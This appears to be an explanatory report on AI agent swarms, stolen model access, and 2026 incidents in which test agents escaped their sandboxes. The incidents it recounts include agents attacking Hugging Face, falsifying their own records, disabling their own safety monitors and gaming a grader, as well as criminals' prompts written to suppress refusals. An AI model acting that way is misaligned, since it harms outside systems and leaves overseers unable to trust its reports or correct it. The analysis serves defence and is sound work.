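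An agent could also combine the two approaches, using a hosted model while it had access and keeping a small local model to look for a new key when it lost that access. The small models in Anthropic's tests made too many mistakes to give much confidence in this plan, but looking for a key is a narrower task than completing a full replication.

Copies could also change over time, since an agent can edit the files that define it and pass the edits on to its copies. If a provider then revoked a key, the copies that had switched to another provider would survive and multiply. The essay's author therefore wants companies to prepare before such agents appear, so they can act while a few revocations might still eliminate them.

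The essay, published in March 2026, described personality replicators as a threat that had not yet appeared. The closest cases from later that year, a backdoor that Google found and an agent that Symantec captured, both had human operators, and the published accounts don't describe either one copying its own files to a new host. These cases confirm that criminals build agents around borrowed models, but not that a personality replicator has spread on its own.

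### Stolen keys

In May 2024, Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking for the theft of model access. In an early experiment that SC Media reported, the security company Permiso leaked a key to its own Amazon account. Attackers tried it within minutes, but heavy use began about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts.

A stolen account belongs to a real company that passed every check and pays its bills, so nothing about the customer looks wrong to the provider. The best clue is a change in how the account is used, which the victim may notice before the provider does. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes one group that tested keys with requests too small to trigger an alert. In several cases the victim had not been using AI services, and the intruders switched them on.

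Revoking the first stolen key may not be enough either, because the attacker may have created other keys or accounts. Google's researchers watched a group they call UNC6993 try to create more keys inside a victim's account. Another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around rate limits. Other intruders left backdoor accounts, one disguised as an internal billing tool.

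Google's November 2026 findings include a botnet that used leaked credentials to make "millions of LLM API calls in approximately 24 hours" before someone revoked the credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Two million calls in a day would be about 23 per second, enough for about 230 agents if each made one call every ten seconds. Google's account doesn't establish that the botnet was running agents, and it may have been serving paying customers. Revoking the credentials ended the calls but wouldn't have removed the malware from the infected devices.

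The attackers in these cases ran up large bills, over $100,000 in a single day at some companies, which helped to expose them. A small swarm that spent $50 a day on the account of a company that normally spends $5,000 a day would raise the bill by only 1%, and might last for months. Investigators are much less likely to hear about such a case, so the short lifetimes in Google's report probably understate how long a careful intruder could keep a key.

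### Buying stolen access

Many of the thieves, rather than use the models themselves, supply what Google calls "LLM Mixers", underground services that pool stolen access and resell it. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of leading models, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. A thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

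Discounts on resold access vary widely. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, puts the largest discounts at 97%. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account. A swarm that bought from such a seller would not have to steal access itself, and a revocation would interrupt it only briefly.

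The swarm would still have to pay for tokens. LLM Mixers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million, so an agent that used 10 million tokens a day would need $1 to $250 a day. An agent that earns a little from scams could afford the low end, but the cheapest tokens probably don't come from the best models. Prices may also rise. Techzine reports that the average price of an AI account doubled in 2026. This could mean that providers were closing accounts faster, or only that more criminals wanted accounts.

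Reselling also creates a weak point. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had revoked their keys. Its customers would all have lost access at once, even if the service used keys from many victims. If police seized the service, every agent using it would be cut off until it found another seller.

### The agent in Symantec's honeypot

In the summer of 2026, Symantec captured the instructions of an agent that was supposed to find its own stolen access to AI models. The company had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

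The prompt came with about 74 tools and instructions to find new targets, break into them, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Some of the tools were for finding more leaked keys and open model servers. In what the operators called "Skynet" mode, the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without approval. Symantec's researchers describe the design in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* as "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next".

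The plan was for the agent to use one stolen model to find the next, which is the closest any of the case reports comes to a swarm obtaining its own supply of models. But Symantec's decoy never executed the tools. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the hijacked model did only the planning, while the attackers' own software carried out the scanning and break-ins. Someone therefore had to keep that software running, and the mining proceeds presumably went to the operators.

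The operators set the limit of 100,000 steps, and nobody knows how far the agent got on a real server. At ten seconds a step, a full run would take more than 11 days. If the calls cost as much as Jet Night's, the run would add about $200,000 to the bill of a victim with a paid account, and someone would probably notice. On a company's own model server, the run would increase the processor's load but add no such bill.

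TechRadar writes that the criminals were able to steal sensitive data, but also that Symantec did not say how many victims were compromised. The instructions show what the agent was for, but not whether it succeeded. The honeypot's total of more than 127,000 outside requests doesn't measure the agent's activity either, because the requests came from tens of thousands of addresses and most were attempts to find model servers or test stolen keys.

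The prompt is indirect evidence that refusals still matter. In it, the operators told the model that reading secret keys was normal development work and banned words such as "illegal" and "I can't" from its code replies. They would hardly have done this if commercial models had always cooperated.

Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) cites a count by SentinelLabs and Censys of 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. The servers were in 130 countries, and about half could take actions as well as produce text. Ollama doesn't require a password by default. No AI company can revoke access to these servers, so each owner has to block access to their own. Many of the servers presumably run small models, which would limit what a swarm could do with them.

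### How much the off switch is worth

How long a swarm can keep running on stolen keys depends on how quickly it finds new ones and how long each one lasts. If it obtains *r* keys a day and each works for *T* days, it has *r* × *T* working keys on average. If keys arrive at random and fail independently, the chance that it has none at a given moment is e^(−*rT*).

If each key lasts a day, as in the botnet case, a swarm that finds one new key a day would be without a model 37% of the time. A swarm that finds five a day would be without one less than 1% of the time, rising to about 8% if defenders cut the lifetime of a key to 12 hours. Faster revocation helps, but it would interrupt a swarm with a good supply of keys more than shut it down.

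An interruption can still be serious for a swarm with no operator, because once its last key fails, it has no model to work out how to get another. It would need spare keys, a fixed program that searched for new ones, or a local model. If a criminal ran the swarm, the criminal could buy more access.

The formula also overestimates the swarm's resilience because keys don't always fail independently. Copies of the same agent send similar instructions whichever key they use, so a provider that has identified one copy can search for the same text in other customers' requests and revoke many keys at once. The agents could reword their instructions to avoid this, but they would also have to disguise their harness and patterns of behavior.

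Such a search normally covers only the provider's own customers. Most AI tools accept requests in the same format, so an agent can often switch providers by changing an address and a key. Google discovered a criminal's attack system, called exploit_agent, that drew on several frontier and local models, which suggests that attackers already like having alternatives. According to *Personality self-replicators*, only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent in March 2026, which left few providers to choose from. Better open-weight models will widen the choice, since any hosting company can offer them.

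When an attacker runs open weights privately, no provider can revoke access to the model. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reports that a suspected China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, ran models inside cloud environments it had broken into. According to Techzine, the group did this to evade API monitoring. The victim or its cloud company would have to discover the intrusion without relying on the content of requests to the model.

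### Identity checks and shared warnings

Providers could make accounts harder to get by asking customers for identity documents. The agents tested in RepliBench completely failed such checks in 2025, so the checks might stop an unaided agent from opening hundreds of accounts. They wouldn't prevent the use of a stolen key, because its owner has already passed, and a criminal can pay someone else to take the check. The checks would mostly burden honest customers, especially students, people without accepted documents and researchers who have reasons to stay anonymous. Providers could reduce this burden by checking only customers who want high limits or the most capable models, though a swarm might then spread its work over many small accounts.

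An agent banned by one provider can still move to the next. To address this, providers could warn each other about stolen keys, payment details and the distinctive text of a malicious agent's instructions. An AI information sharing and analysis centre, proposed in the United States, would exchange such warnings. It could circulate a prompt like the one Symantec captured, and every provider could search for it the same day.

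The main danger of sharing a list of flagged accounts is that every provider repeats one provider's mistake. Suppose a swarm uses 100 of a provider's million accounts, and a detector catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag 99 of the swarm's accounts and about 1,000 that belong to other customers. If every provider acted on the list automatically, those customers could lose access to hosted models everywhere. Someone therefore has to review the cases first, which gives the swarm more time.

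Prompts also contain customers' private documents and source code, so providers can't freely share them with each other. They could share fingerprints of known malicious text instead, but a fingerprint that matches exact wording fails as soon as an agent rewrites a sentence, and a looser one flags more innocent users. OpenClaw makes this problem worse because a rogue copy and a hobbyist's assistant run the same software and may differ only in a few paragraphs of instructions.

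## Test agents that left AI companies' evaluations in 2026

A company that tests its own agents owns both the model and the computers, so it can stop the agents more completely than a provider can by revoking a customer's key. But it first has to notice that something is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect its test agents to an attack on the model hub Hugging Face.

Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined about 1,300 agent transcripts during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their account. It gave them free use of its models but did not otherwise pay for the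 work.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task specifies a software vulnerability that the agent has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared one internal store of software packages, and the agents found ways to use it to pass messages and, later, to reach the internet.

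Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the discussion, and some had budgets that let them run for days.

On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a note in the store asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

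### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting these flags because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that a grader would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up this second check, so the flags would have received full marks. Hundreds of the agents instead spent days trying to fool the grader they expected.

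The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

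The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate answer. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier transcripts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 and the solutions for about 30. An AI model classified the agents, and the researchers had no time to check its work carefully, so the split is uncertain. Both motives concern the test score. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

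### How the agents divided the work

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and no person assigned them to a team. On July 9, a new agent joined the board. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes. The new agent then assigned other agents to replace the target software with an easier version, alter the agents' own transcripts, and interfere with the grading.

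This coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often split up the work they received and passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The coordinator was influential, but other agents led the Hugging Face attack.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file vanished while its owner wasn't responding. A second agent waited, announced a countdown, and uploaded a backup when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent gave others only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan before going ahead. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically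 so that others could verify the sender.

In their report on autonomous hacking systems, Ee and colleagues had left open whether large groups of agents could avoid disrupting each other. The July agents sometimes avoided this, but they also overwrote each other's work, and in an earlier round of tests their combined traffic crashed the store they all depended on.

Some experiments required a group, because an agent's run ends when it submits its answer and it never sees how the scorer treats that answer. Agents near the end of their budgets left behind small programs that reported on the scorer to the board after their runs had finished. One program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Volunteering for these experiments could ruin an agent's own attempt, and other agents sometimes pressed reluctant volunteers to go through with them.

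By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents were much more successful at breaking into Hugging Face, where hundreds of them could immediately build on one agent's discovery.

No one told the agents to cooperate during the test, but OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork. In training, agents normally communicated through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI later found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised a channel, and training had reinforced this behaviour. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became more common as one training run went on. Training a model for teamwork could therefore give it much of the coordination ability that a swarm needs.

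### Was it really a swarm?

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, objected that "swarm" makes an ordinary "prompt management strategy" sound frightening. When an agent works for a long time, the text it sends to the model becomes so long that the model may lose track. Many coding tools therefore have the main agent hand a small piece of work to a fresh agent, which starts with a short prompt and returns only its result.

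That description didn't fit this case, though it does fit many products sold as swarms. Readers pointed out that the agents had started as separate runs with their own tasks and no main agent above them. On September 1, Newport wrote in a correction that METR's details implied many hundreds of independent loops, each delegating little or nothing. He also noted that the messages between them might be less surprising because the model had been trained to cooperate.

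In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for Cisco Talos, Ryan Fetterman (2026) calls these agents a swarm. He sets no minimum number because he applies the term based on how the agents behave together.

Newport's other objection still holds after his correction. Investigators relied heavily on the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, and studies have found that this text doesn't always reflect what led to the action. Models may also repeat science-fiction stories about rogue AI from their training data. Both problems are good reasons to distrust dramatic quotations, and they make the agents' motives less certain. They matter less for the evidence of coordination, which is mostly messages sent, files shared and assignments carried out. One of Newport's readers added that it can still be useful to talk about what agents "believe". If these agents had not expected their transcripts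 to be checked, they would probably have skipped much of what they did.

### Who could stop the agents, and when

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The table combines the dates from the two investigations.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for each other in the package store during training | No known response |
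| May 26 | Reached the internet through the store | An OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the store | An alarm led staff to the test, but they let it continue |
| July 4–7 | Crashed the store with heavy traffic | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Started a new board and reached the internet again | No known response |
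| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19–21 | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI received an alarm on July 19, found the link on July 20 and disclosed it on July 21 |

Erasing the first board achieved little, because agents set up a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. The research model had trained while agents were using the first board. The incident managers hadn't understood what the messages meant, so they fixed the software flaw and restarted the same kind of test.

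Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. The known cases were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, but they show that a company can't assume its logs are accurate when agents can access the systems that produce them.

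Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs but don't know what it was. We can't tell from this whether the group depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary members stopped with them. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, some reported on the board that they had lost access, and some decided to wait for it to return.

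OpenAI needed more than a week to shut everything down after it knew what had happened. It stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 20, and by July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family and locking away the weights. On July 29 it found and stopped one more version of the model that was still in light use.

### No sign of an attempt to live elsewhere

Neither account of the attack describes an agent copying its weights, installing another model outside OpenAI or trying to pay for its own computing power. Every agent ran on OpenAI's computers and used OpenAI's models, so none could act after its run ended.

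The agents had some of what they would have needed to set up elsewhere. They controlled a sandbox that another company's customer had rented, and it could reach the open internet, where anyone can download open weights. The sandbox may have been too small to run a useful model, and the agents used it only to reach other systems and run code. Many agents also accepted losing their own runs if that would produce information for the others. In an interview with CBS News, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, compared a swarm to a bee colony, where all the work serves the survival and reproduction of the hive. Like bees, the July agents divided up work and made sacrifices, but they were working toward a test score and made no copies of themselves.

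Some of the agents' work outlasted them. They had built a tool for sending commands to Hugging Face's servers and used a stranger's account on another service to store files. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents that came to the message board later also picked up the habit of signing messages. A swarm's notes can therefore help agents that had no contact with its original members, if somebody starts new agents where they can find the notes. OpenAI did that unknowingly by running more tests.

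The absence of escape attempts is only modest evidence about what these models would do in other circumstances. The independent investigation covered events up to July 13 and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse under different conditions. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that with its production harness and instructions, the models attacked outside systems during ExploitGym at less than 1% of the earlier rate. If that result holds, paying customers are much less likely to see such behaviour. But criminals can write their own harness and instructions for an open-weight model, so the result offers little reassurance about them.

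### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic found its own incidents only because it checked for them after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had broken into systems at three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months earlier. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

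The models could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the supposedly offline test computers connected. In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it found a real website with the same name and broke into it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. In part of that run, the model identified the account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

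In the second case, the agent came closest to spreading. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The systems ran only the package, and Claude itself stayed on computers that Anthropic and its partner controlled. If they had ended the test, the package could have kept running on those systems, but nothing would have directed it.

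Hugging Face cut off its attackers about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Hundreds of agents had attacked at once, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Anthropic's models left far less to notice. They mostly got in through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords, and apparently nobody would have learned about the break-ins without the review. This suggests that a small, quiet group of agents could last longer on real networks than a large one, though it would be less capable.

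### The British tests and the German wiki

The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned live actions during its own cyber testing, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said the institute's incident was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Because the institute was running the tests itself, it could presumably end them without first finding the agents.

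In another case, outsiders reported in September that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. OpenAI acknowledged the case and called it a "misalignment". Collins (2026) reports in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. As the operator, OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but the wiki's owner and readers had no way of knowing whom to ask to stop them.

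Volunteers then searched the web for the odd names and phrases that the agents reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that the group, Swarmchasers, traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most finds were only a handful of posts, and many weren't independently confirmed. On most of the new sites, the volunteers could read the messages but couldn't tell which company had run the agents. A swarm with no operator might leave similar traces, so messages alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether a swarm had one.

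### Later disclosures

Other companies have also reported hacking incidents. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* mentions cases at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI improved its security, but in September *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported another sandbox escape and a second pause in training.

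Problems also occurred outside tests. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had disabled or weakened their own safety monitoring in two cases (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*). OpenAI didn't know whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a specific tendency to avoid monitoring. If agents ran for months without supervision, such a tendency would probably appear repeatedly. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described a research model that tried to reach the internet after its approved connection had failed.

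In all these OpenAI cases, the agents were working for the company. The cases are evidence that OpenAI struggled to keep its agents within bounds, but not that any of them kept running without the company.

### How the agents compare with real attackers

Fetterman analyzed OpenAI agents that reached public websites and databases over several months from June. He describes their activity as creativity under constraint and doesn't regard it as malicious. The agents lacked ordinary tools such as a web browser, so they used public internet services to store results and get around their restrictions. This left records that outsiders could read.

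Criminals have also begun to use software that directs AI agents in attacks. Fetterman expects these agents to behave like the OpenAI agents in some ways. They would save results where other agents can find them, label themselves to show which agent is doing what, and work in bursts, pausing while the model reasons. Defenders could look for the bursts and pauses without reading any messages, though a legitimate agent would presumably produce a similar pattern.

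The largest difference between criminals and OpenAI's test agents is that criminals mostly build their own infrastructure, so they leave fewer public traces. OpenAI's agents could also try hundreds of approaches in parallel because OpenAI paid for the extra computing, which criminals have to pay for themselves. Fetterman cites an example from Noam Brown of OpenAI in which four agents finish a job in half the time that one would need, so the job uses twice as much computing and costs twice as much.

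A self-operating swarm without money would have to use fewer resources. It would have no infrastructure of its own at first, so it might store its notes on public websites, as the test agents did. Volunteers could then find it the way they found the test agents, but they would have no company to contact.

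## Spread models and the history of botnets: what makes a population of copies grow or die out

Removing one copy of a self-operating swarm achieves little if the other copies replace it the same day. A swarm lasts only if new copies appear at least as fast as people remove old ones. Epidemiologists make the same comparison for infectious diseases, and a simple version needs only three numbers.

### The growth formula

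Suppose each copy makes *a* attempts a day on suitable hosts, meaning machines that it can reach and that could run it. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a copy survives for *L* days on average. Over its lifetime, a copy then produces *R* new ones:

R = a × p × L

The population grows only if R is above 1. While suitable hosts are plentiful, each copy adds *a* × *p* copies a day, and the population loses a fraction 1/*L* of its members a day. The early doubling time in days is therefore

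ln 2 ÷ (a × p − 1/L)

where ln 2 is about 0.69.

In a hypothetical swarm, each copy makes 4 attempts a day to spread, succeeds 33% of the time and survives for one day on average. Each copy therefore produces an average of 1.32 new copies over its lifetime (R = 1.32), and the swarm doubles about every 2.2 days. If defenders halve the survival time, R falls to 0.66 and the swarm shrinks towards extinction. After ten days, a thousand copies would be reduced to about one.

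Even with R above 1, a small swarm can die out by chance. If successes and removals happen at random, a single copy's line dies out with probability 1/R, which is 76% in this example. Starting with ten copies lowers the risk to about 6%. A criminal who releases many copies at once can therefore get past the early stage, when a lone escaped agent would probably die out.

Growth slows as suitable hosts run out, because more attempts land on machines that already hold a copy. If owners clean their machines but leave them vulnerable, the swarm levels off when it occupies 1 − 1/R of the suitable hosts, or 24% here. If they also fix the weakness, the supply of hosts shrinks and the swarm can die out.

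Patching mainly lowers *p*, scarce hardware lowers *a* because copies spend longer searching, and detection lowers *L*. The table shows the effect of each of these changes on the example, followed by two changes that would help the swarm.

| Change to the example | Attempts a day | Success | Survival | R | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 33% | 1 day | 1.32 | Doubles every 2.2 days |
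| Patching | 4 | 20% | 1 day | 0.80 | Halves every 3.5 days |
| Scarcer hardware | 2 | 33% | 1 day | 0.66 | Halves every 2 days |
| Faster detection | 4 | 33% | 12 hours | 0.66 | Halves every day |
| A better model | 4 | 60% | 1 day | 2.40 | Doubles every 12 hours |
| Slower, quieter copies | 2 | 33% | 3 days | 1.98 | Doubles every 2.1 days |

Because the three numbers are multiplied together, the effects of modest defences compound. Cutting each number by 10% would lower R in the example to 0.96.

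### Doubling in an hour or in days

Palisade Research built a public simulator that extrapolates from the replication times and success rates in its experiments. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulated scenario in which Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That takes about 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes.

The number is so high because the simulated targets are unlimited and undefended. Each copy makes about 19 more a day, so defenders would have to remove copies within 76 minutes on average to stop the growth. Another 12 hours at the same rate would bring the total to 169 million, more than 80 times the number of devices in the Kimwolf botnet at its peak, and each copy would need a machine with a large GPU.

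The simulation's total of 13,000 also seems to require every copy to match Opus's success rate of 81%, but in the experiments Opus left behind a weaker Qwen model. If the copies kept the same pace but succeeded 19% of the time, as that Qwen model did on the same target, the original and its descendants would produce about 35 copies in 12 hours. Palisade's researchers call their result an upper limit, and actual spread seems likely to fall far below it.

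Guan and colleagues measured a slower rate for the worm they built. It took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, doubling roughly every 1.2 days, with nobody removing copies. If each copy had survived for ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, R would have been about 5.6. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable and the agents had spent as long on each of the others, R would have been 0.56 and the worm would have died out. In this case, the share of machines that are vulnerable matters at least as much as the worm's skill.

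Anthropic's researchers expect a population of copies on household devices to take days to double, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that they called their estimate of speed and reach rough because it rested on one type of gadget and one past botnet. A botnet of Kimwolf's size could hold 133,000 copies, and reaching that number from one copy takes about 17 doublings. This would take about 15 hours if the population doubled every 53 minutes, or about seven weeks if it doubled every three days.

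A slow swarm also needs its copies to live longer. If a swarm would double every three days without losses, each copy produces 0.23 new ones a day, so R is above 1 only if copies survive for more than 4.3 days on average. A model split across 15 TV boxes could have difficulty surviving that long. If each box stays infected for 60 days on average, the group loses its first box after about four days. It would have to keep recruiting replacements to stay running, even before it made any new copies.

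### The Morris worm and WannaCry

The Morris worm, released on November 2, 1988, infected thousands of computers within a day, roughly a tenth of those on the internet. It used several software flaws and guessed passwords, so fixing one weakness would not have kept it out. But it often infected the same machine repeatedly, and the extra copies slowed computers so badly that administrators noticed at once. They disconnected machines while researchers analyzed the worm and shared fixes, and the outbreak was largely over within days. In the formula, the worm had a high *a* × *p*, but its repeated infections lowered *L* by getting it noticed.

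WannaCry spread in May 2017 through a single Windows flaw. A commenter on a post by the security expert Schneier (2026) notes that a patch had been available for months before the attack. Many organisations had not installed it, so patching had reduced the number of vulnerable computers but had not eliminated them.

A kill switch stopped the first wave of WannaCry. Each copy checked whether a certain web address existed and shut down if it did. The researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address in the code and registered it on the first day of the outbreak, without knowing what effect that would have.

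The growth formula assumes that copies disappear independently, so it can't represent an event like this. One action that disables every copy can end an outbreak, however large R is. Revoking a shared cloud key would disable every copy in a swarm that depended on it, but a swarm that runs its own weights may have no equivalent weakness.

### Conficker's survivors

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of computers. Each day, its copies generated new web addresses and looked there for instructions. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block those addresses before Conficker's author could use them. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, but the group still blocked most of them.

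This took most of the botnet out of its author's control, but it didn't clean the infected computers. Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. They compared 62 countries and saw no effect from national centres set up to help people remove such infections. Owners had little reason to act, since the worm no longer did anything they could see.

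Blocking the addresses was enough against Conficker because its copies needed orders. A self-operating swarm with its own model could continue without orders, so defenders would have to remove the copies from infected machines, which they failed to do with Conficker. The swarm would probably be somewhat easier to notice, because running a model puts a much heavier load on a machine than waiting for instructions.

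### FritzFrog and P2Pinfect

Some botnets have no central server. The security company Guardicore described one such botnet, FritzFrog, in 2020, after it had been spreading for about eight months. Its infected servers exchanged lists of targets directly and divided them up so that no two attacked the same machine. FritzFrog tried passwords on millions of addresses but got into only about 500 servers. It faded, then came back in late 2021 and infected about 1,500 more. Nobody could shut it down at a single point, but it stayed small because strong passwords kept *p* tiny.

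In 2023, researchers at Palo Alto Networks discovered P2Pinfect, a worm that spread through Redis, a widely used database program. Over two weeks, they counted about 307,000 Redis systems communicating on the public internet and judged that 934 of them (0.3%) might be vulnerable. Installing updates and keeping Redis off the open internet prevented infection by that route. The worm's developers then built a version for the kind of chip in many home routers.

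Defenders have sometimes beaten decentralised botnets by joining them. In 2014, police and security companies fed false lists of neighbours to machines in the GameOver Zeus botnet, so the machines connected to the defenders' servers instead of to each other. AI agents that share targets and discoveries also have to decide which messages to trust. Signing their messages would help, unless a defender captured a copy along with its signing key.

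Experts disagree about how much the lack of an off switch matters. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver says an AI that spread across many devices without a central service might be difficult to contain. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. The FritzFrog botnet gives both views some support, because it was hard to remove but infected very few machines.

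### Kimwolf and the size of the pool

Kimwolf was about a thousand times larger than FritzFrog. Cybernews reported in 2025 that Kimwolf included more than 1.8 million Android devices and briefly passed Google in a ranking of top websites, presumably because the bots contacted its control server so often.

Kimwolf got past home routers by abusing residential proxy services, which relay customers' traffic through ordinary homes, sometimes using software preinstalled on cheap TV boxes. From there it could reach other devices on the same home network.

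Defenders repeatedly took down Kimwolf's control addresses in late 2025. Its operators moved the addresses to a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no domain company could delete them. Benjamin Brundage of the security company Synthient saw the botnet grow back from almost nothing to about two million devices in a couple of days. Closing the route through the proxy services was a more promising defence, because it cut off the supply of new devices.

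Kimwolf shows that there are enough hosts for a swarm of more than 100,000 slow agents. The botnet recovered quickly because it ran a fixed script against identical, unprotected devices and because people directed the rebuilding. An agent that had to reason about how to get into each device could not match that speed. Tom's Hardware notes that a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

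### What changes when malware can reason

In a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that a single patch or shared warning can stop a conventional botnet everywhere at once, but that defenders lose this advantage against adaptive agents.

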